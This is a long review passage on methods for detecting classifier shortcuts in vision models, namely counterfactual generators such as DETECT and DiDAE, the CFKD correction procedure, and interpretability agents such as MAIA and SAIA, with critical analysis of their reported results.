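*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, ECED. It encodes a photograph, adds noise, removes the noise guided by a text description of the target class, and decodes the result. It then uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust the latent input, and repeats the process. An attribution method picks the region that matters most for the original class, and ECED sets the gradient to zero everywhere else. In one example, ECED turns an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat by making its fur longer and fluffier.

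The fur may not come entirely from the classifier, though, because the diffusion model received a description of a Persian cat and would probably have generated long fur anyway. Restricting the region also means that if the attribution method misses the background, the search cannot show that the classifier relies on it.

Other methods use information from a second classifier. DVCE does this when the original classifier's gradient differs too much from that of a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. Luu and colleagues object that the resulting picture may explain the second classifier rather than the original. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) instead trains a copy of the original classifier to have smoother gradients, because adversarial examples can exist even among realistic images. When SCE makes several counterfactuals for one photograph, it also blocks changes it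 has already used, so that each one alters something new.

In these searches, the gradient determines what changes, and a person has to work out afterwards what changed. The alternative is to choose one attribute first, change it, and measure the effect.

### DETECT: changing one channel of a generator

DETECT, the method that Chen and colleagues built around their definition of a spurious feature, does this with a StyleGAN, the type of generator that Mimicry also uses. Its thousands of "style channels" each adjust one aspect of the picture, from shape and pose in the early, coarse layers to texture and lighting in the later, fine ones. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, DETECT works as follows:

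1. Sample random numbers, let the generator turn them into style channels s and a face G(s), and record the classifier's logit F(G(s)).
2. Compute the gradient ∂F(G(s))/∂s by working backwards through the classifier and then the generator. This gives one number per channel.
3. Keep the channels with the largest gradients, 15 from each coarse or middle layer and 5 from each fine layer.
4. Change one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should make the classifier less confident, and generate the face again. If the logit shifts by more than the threshold τ, the channel is "influential".
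5. Show a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) the original face, the edited face and a map of the differences. Ask whether glasses have appeared or disappeared.

Suppose the logit for a face with glasses is 5 and the threshold τ is 40% of that, or 2. Changing one channel raises the eyebrows, and the logit falls to 2.4. The shift of 2.6 exceeds τ and the glasses are still there, so the eyebrows count as a spurious feature for this classifier.

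If an edit does add or remove glasses, DETECT continues with that channel. It adjusts the size of the change until the image lies just across the decision boundary, then has the vision-language model label the new image. If that label differs from the classifier's answer, the classifier has failed on a task-relevant feature.

Step 2 is where gradients save the time mentioned earlier:

| Screening method | Time | Average drop in confidence |
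|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.5 seconds | 0.51 |
| Gradient averaged over ten noisy copies | 5.8 seconds | 0.58 |
| Finite differences, no gradients | 139.5 seconds | 0.06 |

Finite differences are slow because they require changing one channel at a time. The much smaller drop in confidence is harder to explain, because a finite difference estimates the same slope that the gradient gives exactly, so the two rankings should be similar. A poorly chosen step size or rounding errors may be responsible. If so, a more careful black-box version would be more accurate but just as slow.

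### The eyeglasses experiment

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. One was a ResNet50 with all of its weights trained on the task. The other was SWAG ViT, a vision transformer with frozen weights and a small trainable classifier on top. They chose SWAG ViT because earlier work had reported that it resisted spurious correlations.

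| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on eyeglasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Edited images with a shift above τ | 548 | 524 |
| Different channels responsible | 236 | 450 |
| Channels responsible in more than one image | 94 | 60 |
| Edits through those repeated channels, relevant / spurious | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
| Repeated channels, relevant / spurious | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Relevant share of repeated channels, as reported | 0.65 | 0.41 |

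The two classifiers differ by half a percentage point in accuracy, yet most of the ResNet50's influential channels affect the glasses and most of SWAG ViT's do not. The ResNet50's strongest spurious features included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG ViT's included the width and contour of the face and the lighting.

However, the relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number of channels selected. For the ResNet50, 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels make 104, but only 94 were selected. For SWAG ViT, 39 and 56 make 95, but only 60 were selected. The method is supposed to give each channel a single label by majority vote over several images, so the totals should match. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

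The most likely reason is that some channels appear in both counts, because the same edit removed the glasses from one face but not from another. In that case, 10 of the ResNet50's 94 channels and 35 of SWAG ViT's 60 would be ambiguous. A channel whose effect varies this much does not represent a single attribute, so we cannot trace a shift in the logit to a particular attribute.

Despite this problem, the ResNet50 has a higher relevant share than SWAG ViT, but the size of the gap depends on how the share is calculated. Leaving out the ambiguous channels gives 69% for the ResNet50 (58 of 84) and 16% for SWAG ViT (4 of 25). Counting edited images instead of channels gives 79% and 33%.

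Dropping channels that mattered in only one image also affected the two classifiers unequally, removing 24% of the ResNet50's influential edits and 68% of SWAG ViT's. SWAG ViT's figure is therefore based on less than a third of its influential edits, and nobody knows whether the dropped ones were mostly spurious too.

The threshold can also exaggerate reliance. Because τ is 40% of the original logit, a face with a logit of 0.5 needs a shift of only 0.2, while one with a logit of 10 needs a shift of 4. A classifier that is unsure about many generated faces will have more channels counted as influential, whatever features it uses.

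The vision-language model's judgments may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues checked several such models against 69 people who answered 1,069 questions, and found that the models had more trouble deciding whether an edit was relevant than labelling the final image. The researchers also counted an edit as relevant if it clearly changed the glasses, even if it slightly changed something else. This rule is reasonable for a generator that cannot separate attributes perfectly, but it can hide a spurious feature that changes along with the glasses.

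### Comparison with Mimicry, and repair

Mimicry, which blends the latent coordinates of two images, can also find inputs near a decision boundary. To compare it fairly with DETECT, Chen and colleagues used a simplified DETECT that skips the vision-language model and tries every channel with a large gradient. Times below are in seconds per test. The change to the image is measured as a distance between 0 and 1, and a lower distance to the boundary is better.

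| Task | Time, DETECT / Mimicry | Change to the image | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 1.3 / 96.8 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 / 96.3 | 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.57 / 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 / 51.0 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 / 12.3 | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.42 |

DETECT changed the images much less than Mimicry did on every task. Mimicry came closer to the boundary for cars, and neither was clearly closer for dog breeds. DETECT's times probably exclude the screening step, since screening alone took 5.5 seconds on faces. With those seconds added, DETECT would still be much faster on faces and cars but only slightly faster on dogs.

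The full version of DETECT, which uses only task-relevant channels, did worse than Mimicry on gender, with a distance of 2.44. Chen and colleagues suggest that gender depends on many parts of a face, so no single channel can change it enough. Any method that edits one attribute at a time will have the same difficulty with a class that depends on several attributes.

They then retrained the last layer of the ResNet50 on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated images. Accuracy on generated images near the boundary rose from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on ordinary CelebA photographs stayed at 99.7%. The generated test images were new to the classifier, but they came from the same generator and were labelled by the same vision-language model as the generated training images, so the result shows only that the classifier learned to handle this kind of image. Running DETECT again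 on the retrained classifier would show whether eyebrows and clothing still shift its output.

### DiDAE: moving along one direction of a frozen model

DETECT can only edit faces that its own generator produced, and it needs a StyleGAN for each kind of image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE), which edits real photographs.

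DiDAE starts with a large pretrained image model such as CLIP and leaves its weights unchanged. The model turns a photograph into a list of numbers z, its representation. A dictionary supplies directions in this space, each meant to stand for one recognisable property, and the coefficient c of a direction v measures how strongly the photograph has that property. The edit is a single addition:

z′ = z + (c′ − c)·v

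The new coefficient c′ is the highest or lowest coefficient for this direction across a set of ordinary images. This makes the change as large as the data support, so nobody has to choose a step size. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image, using a code extracted from the original photograph to preserve what z does not determine, such as pose and layout.

To find out which of several thousand directions a classifier uses, DiDAE narrows them down in stages:

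1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the dictionary coefficients, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Only directions with a nonzero weight remain.
2. For each photograph and remaining direction, calculate whether the largest allowed edit would change the formula's answer.
3. Decode the edits that pass into images, and run the real classifier on them.
4. Turn each image back into a representation, and check that the coefficient moved the intended way. If it did and the classifier's answer changed, the edit is a "verified flip".

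The second stage is easy to follow in the cow-and-camel model, where the formula is the model itself. The logit for a cow on grass is 2.5. The background has a weight of 2, so it would have to change by 2.5/2 = 1.25 to reach the boundary, and it can change by 2, from grass to sand. The shape has a weight of 0.5, so it would have to change by 2.5/0.5 = 5, but it can change by only 2. DiDAE would therefore decode the background edit and skip the shape edit.

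Given a suitable dictionary and decoder, all of these stages need only black-box access to the classifier, because the fitted formula replaces the classifier's gradients in choosing what to vary.

### Freight cars and rail tracks

Bender and colleagues applied DiDAE to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. The dictionary was a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions in CLIP's representation space. The classifier used features from DINOv3, a different pretrained model, so the dictionary was not tailored to the classifier.

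Researchers usually explore such a dictionary by looking for the directions with the highest activations. In these photographs, the most active direction was one for trains. Since both classes are railway cars, it did not show how the classifier tells them apart.

The top direction in DiDAE's ranking was labelled "bin", but it changed the body of the freight car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks ranked second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

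The images also showed that "tracks" was an imprecise name for the direction, which produced a central view down a receding railway line rather than rails anywhere in the picture. Many of the edits rebuilt the whole scene, often leaving no car, and the classifier labelled the empty track "freight car". This is good evidence that such a view is enough to produce that label, much as a bird feeder was enough for "hummingbird". It is weaker evidence about what the view adds when a car is present, because many of the edits also removed the car.

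A second experiment showed why the checks in the last two stages matter. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats with a visible water jet and lifeboats without one. DiDAE ranked the water jet first. The formula predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 occurred in the real classifier and 92 passed the final check. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 were verified.

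The researchers had used the water-jet direction itself to select the training photographs, so they knew the dictionary contained a matching direction. This made the test somewhat easier than finding an unknown shortcut, which would not appear in the ranking if the dictionary had no direction for it.

A verified flip also confirms only that the intended coefficient moved. Other properties may have moved with it, as the vanishing railway cars show.

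### Speed and benchmark scores

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with gradient-based methods on three tasks, each with a known misleading cue. In Square, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the misleading cue is the brightness of the background. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is the person's sex. In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumours in tissue images, and the cue is the colouring used by each hospital.

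The flip rate below is the share of images for which an edit changed the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. Repair is the share of the remaining error that retraining on the method's images removed, averaged over every combination of class and cue. FastDiME is a faster diffusion-based method.

| Task | Method | Images per second | Flip rate | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
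| Square | DiDAE | 47.8 | 82% | 77% |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 92% | 91% |
| | FastDiME | 2.4 | 7% | 66% |
| CelebA-Blond | DiDAE | 14.3 | 59% | 36% |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 97% | 23% |
| | FastDiME | 1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Camelyon17 | DiDAE | 0.35 | 58% | 35% |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 43% | 22% |
| | FastDiME | 0.43 | 35% | 15% |

DiDAE was about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on Square and 17 times as fast on Camelyon17, because it needs one addition and one pass through the decoder, while SCE needs hundreds of gradient steps. DiDAE's repairs were better than SCE's on CelebA-Blond and worse on Square. They were also better on Camelyon17, but that difference is uncertain because DiDAE's results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE was run only once.

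SCE's 97% flip rate on faces overstates its success, because many of its edits painted masks or textures over the face that fooled both the classifier and the copy. A high flip rate can therefore come from the adversarial patterns that counterfactuals are meant to avoid. Meaningless patterns should not help retraining, so Bender and colleagues give the repair score the most weight.

In many cases, DiDAE's lower rate can be explained by the classifier's use of both hair colour and sex rather than by a flaw in the method. Changing only one attribute left the other as evidence for the original class, so the classifier could predict either class.

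On Square and CelebA-Blond, DiDAE also had help that an investigator would not normally have, because the researchers built its dictionaries from labelled attributes. The CelebA-Blond dictionary contained only two directions, hair colour and sex. The scores on these two datasets measure how well DiDAE edits a known cue, while the railway and fireboat experiments test whether it can find one.

### Do counterfactuals help correct a model?

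If a counterfactual exposes a shortcut, training on it should weaken the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) develop and test a procedure for this, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. CFKD generates counterfactuals for the training images and shows each original image with its counterfactual to a teacher, either a person or a more reliable model. The teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed. If a cow on grass has become a cow on sand and the classifier now answers "camel", the teacher judges that the image still shows a cow, and CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "cow". CFKD discards counterfactuals that do show a camel, and then retrains the classifier.

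Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other correction methods. They used small training sets of about 1,000 images, in which the misleading cue usually matched the label 98% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue for six of their nine tests:

| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background brightness | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
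| Smiling, opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumours, hospital colouring | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumours, cue imbalanced in one class only | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD was best in six of the nine tests and second in two. In the remaining test, it left average accuracy unchanged, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. CFKD barely beat a much simpler method, which retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images, on the follicle images. These are the most realistic test because the researchers did not strengthen the correlation artificially.

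The comparison does not independently confirm CFKD, although it is called a reproducibility study. Sidney Bender was the lead author of the CFKD paper and a co-author of the comparison, and the two papers report identical CFKD scores for the five tasks they share.

All the methods compared also had information that is hard to get in practice. The other methods received correct labels for the misleading cue, while CFKD's teacher was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. Someone with such a model could use it directly instead of correcting another classifier. A human expert is the realistic substitute, and in a test on Square, a human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the model did. A teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit comes from the teacher's judgments and not just from having more images.

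How the counterfactuals were made mattered as much as who judged them. Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with four different generators of counterfactuals:

| Task | Before correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tumours | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE filters the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model and then restores the parts of the image that changed least. It did almost as well as SCE when the cue was a small watermark, but had no effect when the cue was the whole background. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a preference for features that cover few pixels. A method with this preference can miss a shortcut entirely, so an investigator who used only ACE might conclude that the background did not matter.

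CFKD also worked on Square and on the watermark task when the cue matched the label in every training image. In these two tasks, a generator could produce combinations missing from its training data, which eases the earlier concern about cows on sand. But both cues are simple changes in brightness or opacity, and new combinations of complex objects are probably harder to produce.

After Bender and colleagues used the same procedure to retrain the railway classifier on DiDAE's track images, its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This small gain is hard to interpret because the original classifier had made only two mistakes on photographs with tracks, one among 28 freight cars and one among 17 passenger cars. Correcting the freight-car mistake alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, so the whole improvement may come from a single photograph.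 The fireboat result is more convincing. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet, where the shortcut did the most harm, and only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one.

DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work, because one decision can cover every image edited along the same direction. On Square, judging each direction once worked as well as judging each image separately. On CelebA-Blond, it lowered the repair score from 33% to 21%, because edits along one direction did not all change the same thing.

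For a classifier built directly on the pretrained model's features, removing the misleading direction from the representation achieved a repair score of 23% on CelebA-Blond, compared with 71% for retraining on edited images. Bender and colleagues think the pretrained model represents the same property along several directions, so information about it remains after one is removed. If so, the classifier may still rely on a property even when editing one direction has little effect.

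Counterfactuals made after a correction can show whether the classifier's reliance has changed. Bender and colleagues found that counterfactuals for the follicle classifier changed the follicle's size before the correction, and afterwards changed its inner cells, which are the proper evidence. Counterfactuals for the blond-hair classifier changed make-up before the correction and hair colour afterwards. These are selected examples, but CFKD also measures feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the correct answer has changed. If feedback accuracy is low, most of the changes that flip the classifier's answer should not have done so. Measuring it requires no labels for the misleading cue.

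## Agents that propose and test hypotheses about vision models

DETECT and DiDAE find a change that alters a classifier's output, and then a person or another model has to describe what changed. In an agent, a language model first proposes a feature in words, then has other models generate or edit images with and without it, and revises the proposal based on the network's scores. Each feature is therefore named before it is tested, but the search can only cover features that the language model proposes and an image generator can produce.

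The language model also uses its general knowledge, rather than a gradient, to choose what to vary. Cows and grass go together in its training data, so it will propose that a cow classifier relies on grass. The classifier probably learned the shortcut for the same reason. The language model is much less likely to propose the padding at the edge of a photograph, which one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers used to recognise aeroplanes.

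### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write short Python programs that run experiments on a network. The programs can fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activate a chosen unit, generate new images from a description, or edit existing ones, as in one experiment that added antelope horns to a horse. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also send the images to a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to the earlier experiments.

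To test MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues used existing object-detection models to build 85 artificial "neurons", each responding to a feature they had chosen. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73% of comparisons with those of MILAN, a model that labels a unit in one pass from the images that activate it most, and in 53% of comparisons with those of human experts using the same tools as MAIA.

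Another experiment used MAIA to make a network rely less on image backgrounds. The researchers tested a network trained on images of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background, on images with the backgrounds switched. They picked the 50 most informative units in the last layer and had MAIA choose the ones that responded to a breed regardless of the background. They then trained a new final classifier on the chosen units, using the original unbalanced data.

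| Units used | Accuracy with switched backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| The 22 most informative | 75.7% |
| 23 chosen using MILAN | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| The 22 most informative, using balanced data | 86.5% |

Nearly half of the improvement came from narrowing 512 units to 50 before MAIA was used. The rest is good evidence that MAIA's experiments separated units that respond to dogs from units that respond to backgrounds, since a statistical method that selected the same number of units did worse. Rott Shaham and colleagues still found that MAIA needed human guidance, because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its hypotheses and to draw conclusions from very few images.

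### SAIA and its self-evaluation

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, addressed the first of these problems by making the agent test its own conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, studies a network's output instead of a single unit. Given a target such as "vase", it looks for features that raise or lower the network's score for vases. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and has six actions:

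1. Get the network's score for an image.
2. Retrieve the highest-scoring images from a fixed collection.
3. Generate images from a description.
4. Edit an image.
5. Summarise what several images have in common.
6. Display images, text and results in a running notebook.

SAIA combines these actions in programs until it reaches a conclusion, such as "the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings". A separate copy of the language model then writes two sets of prompts for pictures of teddy bears. Only the first set includes the educational setting, and everything else is supposed to vary. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it looks at which pictures scored unexpectedly and starts another round. In this example, pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored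 highest, so SAIA switched to the hypothesis that such interaction raises the score.

The cow-and-camel model shows how an unexpected score can help SAIA revise a conclusion. Suppose SAIA first concludes that the model scores cows higher on farms, and tests this with ten pictures of cows on farms and ten of cows elsewhere. Seven of the farm pictures show grass and three show sandy ground, while two of the others show grass in a city park and eight show sand. Each cow on grass has a logit of 2.5 and each cow on sand −1.5, so the averages are 1.3 for the farm group and −0.7 for the other. The conclusion correctly predicts whether the model will answer "cow" for 15 of the 20 pictures. Grass explains the five exceptions, because the three farm cows with low scores are on sand and the two park cows with high scores are on grass. A new test comparing grass with sand would give averages of 2.5 and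 −1.5, and the presence of grass would correctly predict all 20 answers.

If every farm had been grassy and every other place sandy, "farms" would also have predicted all 20 answers, and SAIA would have stopped with the wrong feature. Its self-evaluation compares two groups of different images, not counterfactual pairs, so it cannot show which feature the model responds to when the image generator always draws two together. The agent can find out by editing a single image during its earlier experiments, but it has to propose that edit itself.

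Li and colleagues limit SAIA to 10 rounds, after which it returns the conclusion that best matched the network's behaviour. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and 10 rounds cost about $3.

### A benchmark of simulated reliance

Li and colleagues built 130 models that each rely on a known attribute, to measure how often SAIA identifies that attribute correctly. The models cover 18 kinds of reliance: five colours, two materials, six settings, four demographic groups (women, men, younger people and older people), and the object's state, such as whether a vase has flowers in it. About 30 of the models were deliberately given an unusual reliance, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit.

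Each model combines two existing networks. One detects the object and gives it a score O(x). The other checks whether the chosen attribute is present. If the object is missing, the model returns a low random score, and otherwise

- score(x) = O(x) if the attribute is present
- score(x) = (1 − α)·O(x) if it is absent

The paper also describes α as the multiplier itself, but it says that a higher α means stronger reliance, which is true only of the version above. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, a bird that would score 0.8 on a beach scores 0.08 elsewhere when α is 0.9, and 0.4 when α is 0.5.

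The main measure is a predictiveness score, the share of 20 generated images for which a description correctly predicts a high or low score, as in the farm example. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds at both levels of α, approaching the score of the true description. It ended above the scores of a one-pass method like MILAN, an agent like MAIA with the same tools and language model as SAIA, and the best of ten such agents. Scores were lower for weaker reliance and for the models with unusual preferences. The paper plots the scores as curves without printing the values.

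Some of this rise was to be expected, because SAIA revises its answers using nearly the same test that produces the final score. The comparison with ten agents partly controls for this, since the researchers also chose the best of the ten by its predictiveness. SAIA still beat that agent, which suggests that learning from a failed test helps more than just trying again.

A second comparison suggests a smaller advantage. GPT-4 compared two candidate descriptions with the true one and picked the closer. With α at 0.9, it picked SAIA's description over each alternative's in 59–62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. A 60% rate would result if SAIA's description were better for a fifth of the models and GPT-4 chose at random for the rest.

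Li and colleagues also built ten models with two attributes each. Five gave a high score only when both attributes were present, as in a bench that is wooden and on a beach. The other five required only one of the two.

| | SAIA found both | SAIA found one | SAIA found neither | MAIA-style agent found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either attribute enough | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

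Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does poorly on the second type because it stops after finding one attribute. That can't fully explain the failures, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five cases. Either attribute can also hide the effect of removing the other, as in the earlier model that responded to a cow or grass. One of these models responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA described it as preferring traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings.

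### What success on the benchmark shows

No network in the benchmark learned its reliance from data, which makes the task easier. Every model has one or two hidden attributes, each of which can be described in a short phrase. Except for demographic attributes, a vision-language model checks the image against that phrase. SAIA's image generator also works from phrases, so a picture generated from "a bird on a beach" is very likely to pass a check for a bird on a beach. A trained network might respond to pale sand, a flat horizon or the colour blue, and a picture of a beach would not show which of these it relied on.

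The simulated reliance is also unusually strong and consistent. With α at 0.9, a missing attribute always lowers the score by 90%. By contrast, the natural-feature triggers that Casper and colleagues trained into a real network worked less than half the time.

SAIA's instructions give it another advantage. They list types of bias to consider, including settings and demographic groups, and give two examples of a good answer: a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on a beach. White and beach are both among the 18 kinds in the benchmark. These hints probably make SAIA's success rate higher than it would be for an unfamiliar kind of feature, though they don't affect the comparison with the other agents if those agents received the same instructions.

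The benchmark is therefore more informative when an agent fails than when it succeeds, because an agent that cannot find a clean, strong, easily named preference is unlikely to find a messy one in a trained network. The benchmark also allows controlled comparisons that real networks do not, such as changing only the strength of the reliance. Running SAIA on Casper and colleagues' altered network would be a good next test, because that network did learn its triggers and their causes are known.

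### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used networks, CLIP and YOLOv8. CLIP scored images by how well they matched a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". The YOLOv8 model was an object detector trained for driving. According to SAIA's reports, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

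The researchers then chose real photographs with and without each feature to see whether the pattern held. The table gives average scores, which are not comparable between the two networks.

| Network and target | Suspected feature | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
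| YOLOv8, biker | Viewing angle | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference has the expected sign, but the sizes vary. For CLIP, the gap shrank on real photographs, from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses, a fifth target. CLIP's scores usually fall within a narrow range, so even small gaps may matter, but the averages alone don't show whether these gaps are larger than chance would produce.

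The YOLOv8 gaps were much larger on real photographs than on generated ones, possibly because the photographs with and without crosswalks also differed in other ways. Pedestrians on a crosswalk are often close to the camera and in full view, while those elsewhere may be distant or partly hidden behind cars. One could test the effect of the crosswalk itself by painting out the stripes under a pedestrian and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

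These dependencies may or may not be shortcuts. A driving system should detect pedestrians wherever they cross, so the crosswalk is irrelevant to the task. The classroom case is less clear, because often nothing else in a photograph indicates that an adult is a teacher. Li and colleagues intend SAIA only to reveal such dependencies, and leave the user to judge whether they are shortcuts.

### Starting from a list of candidate biases

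A simpler approach is to have a language model write the whole list of attributes that a classifier might rely on in advance. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) does this using only a written description of the task and its classes. For the class "birdhouse", the language model might propose shape as an attribute, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. It then writes a caption for each value, and the method retrieves matching photographs from a large unlabelled collection. The caption serves as the label, so nobody has to label the photographs.

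The bias score of an attribute value is the classifier's accuracy on photographs with that value minus its average accuracy on the other values of the same attribute. Suppose the accuracy is 90% for rectangular birdhouses, 80% for cylindrical ones and 50% for spherical ones. The score for spherical is 0.50 − (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = −0.35, so the classifier does worse on spherical birdhouses than on the other shapes.

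Guimard and colleagues applied the method to a face-attribute model and four ImageNet classifiers. They found biases beyond those annotated in the datasets, and the method outperformed Bias-to-Text, an earlier method that needs correctly labelled images.

Real photographs avoid the oddities of generated ones, but they are not counterfactual pairs. If spherical birdhouses tend to hang in dense foliage, the classifier may be failing because of the leaves rather than the shape. Retrieval mistakes also count against the classifier. If a search for spherical birdhouses returns paper lanterns, the classifier is marked wrong for correctly identifying them.

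*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to list likely difficulties, taking into account factors such as object attributes and image quality. It then uses the list to search for groups of errors.

LANCE, a 2023 system, edits images instead of retrieving them. It captions a real photograph, has a language model change one part of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, and edits the photograph to match. The original and edited photographs form a counterfactual pair, and comparing a vision model's outputs on the pair is closer to a test of reliance than comparing its outputs on two groups of photographs.

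Neither LANCE nor Classifier-to-Bias uses the classifier's responses to decide what to try next. For example, Classifier-to-Bias can report low accuracy on spherical birdhouses, but an agent could then test whether the shape or the foliage was responsible.

### Does access to the network's internals lead to better hypotheses?

SAIA, Classifier-to-Bias and LANCE need only black-box access, whereas MAIA reads the activations of individual units. Comparing SAIA with the MAIA-style agent does not show whether access to activations helps, because both agents studied the same outputs with the same tools in that experiment.

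*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. It describes what a unit responds to using only the unit's activation on each image, without weights or gradients. It begins with ImageNet class names, some that activate the unit strongly and some chosen at random. In each round, a small language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, a final step tries to summarise the best concepts in one phrase. In one case, the method moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

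In tests on 100 units from each of six networks, images generated from LINE's label activated the unit more than a random photograph did 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the next-best method. About a quarter of the winning labels were concepts that weren't on the starting list. However, across ordinary photographs, the correlation between how well an image matched the label and how strongly it activated the unit averaged only about 0.05. This was the highest of the four methods, but it means that even a good label for what strongly activates a unit explains little of how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

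Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared LINE with two methods that use gradients, DEXTER and DiffExplainer. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs no images from the classifier's training data. Like DiG-IN, it passes gradients back through a diffusion model, but it uses them to improve the words of a prompt. A vision-language model then writes a report on the classifier's likely biases. DiffExplainer instead adjusts a prompt that need not correspond to real words.

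LINE's images activated the units more than DEXTER's on average. DiffExplainer's images often activated them more than LINE's, but contained more meaningless visual patterns. LINE did poorly on a unit linked to graduation clothing, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of related class names in its starting list. Gradients should help most in such cases, because they can lead the search towards something nobody has suggested. But the comparison measures how strongly the images activate a unit, not how often each method finds a feature that affects the classifier's decision.

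Internal access can also make test images unnecessary. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision-language model an empty image, activates one sparse autoencoder direction inside its image encoder, and asks the model what it sees. The paper reports that this brings out lower-level features and avoids some biases of descriptions based on example images, but it presents the method as a complement to those descriptions.

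Some evidence, though from language models rather than vision models, also suggests that good guesses don't require access to a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) revisits published cases in which interpretability tools had found the cause of some odd behaviour. Given only a description of the behaviour, language models named that cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case and model. The paper suggests that such tools should meet a harder standard by finding a cause that a leading model would miss in 10 to 100 guesses.

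None of these experiments measures whether internal access helps an agent find the features that a vision model relies on. Researchers could test this by running the same agent twice on a network with learned triggers, once with only the output scores and once with pictures from a gradient-based method such as robust feature-level adversaries. If the second run found more triggers after the same number of experiments, the gradients would have improved the hypotheses.

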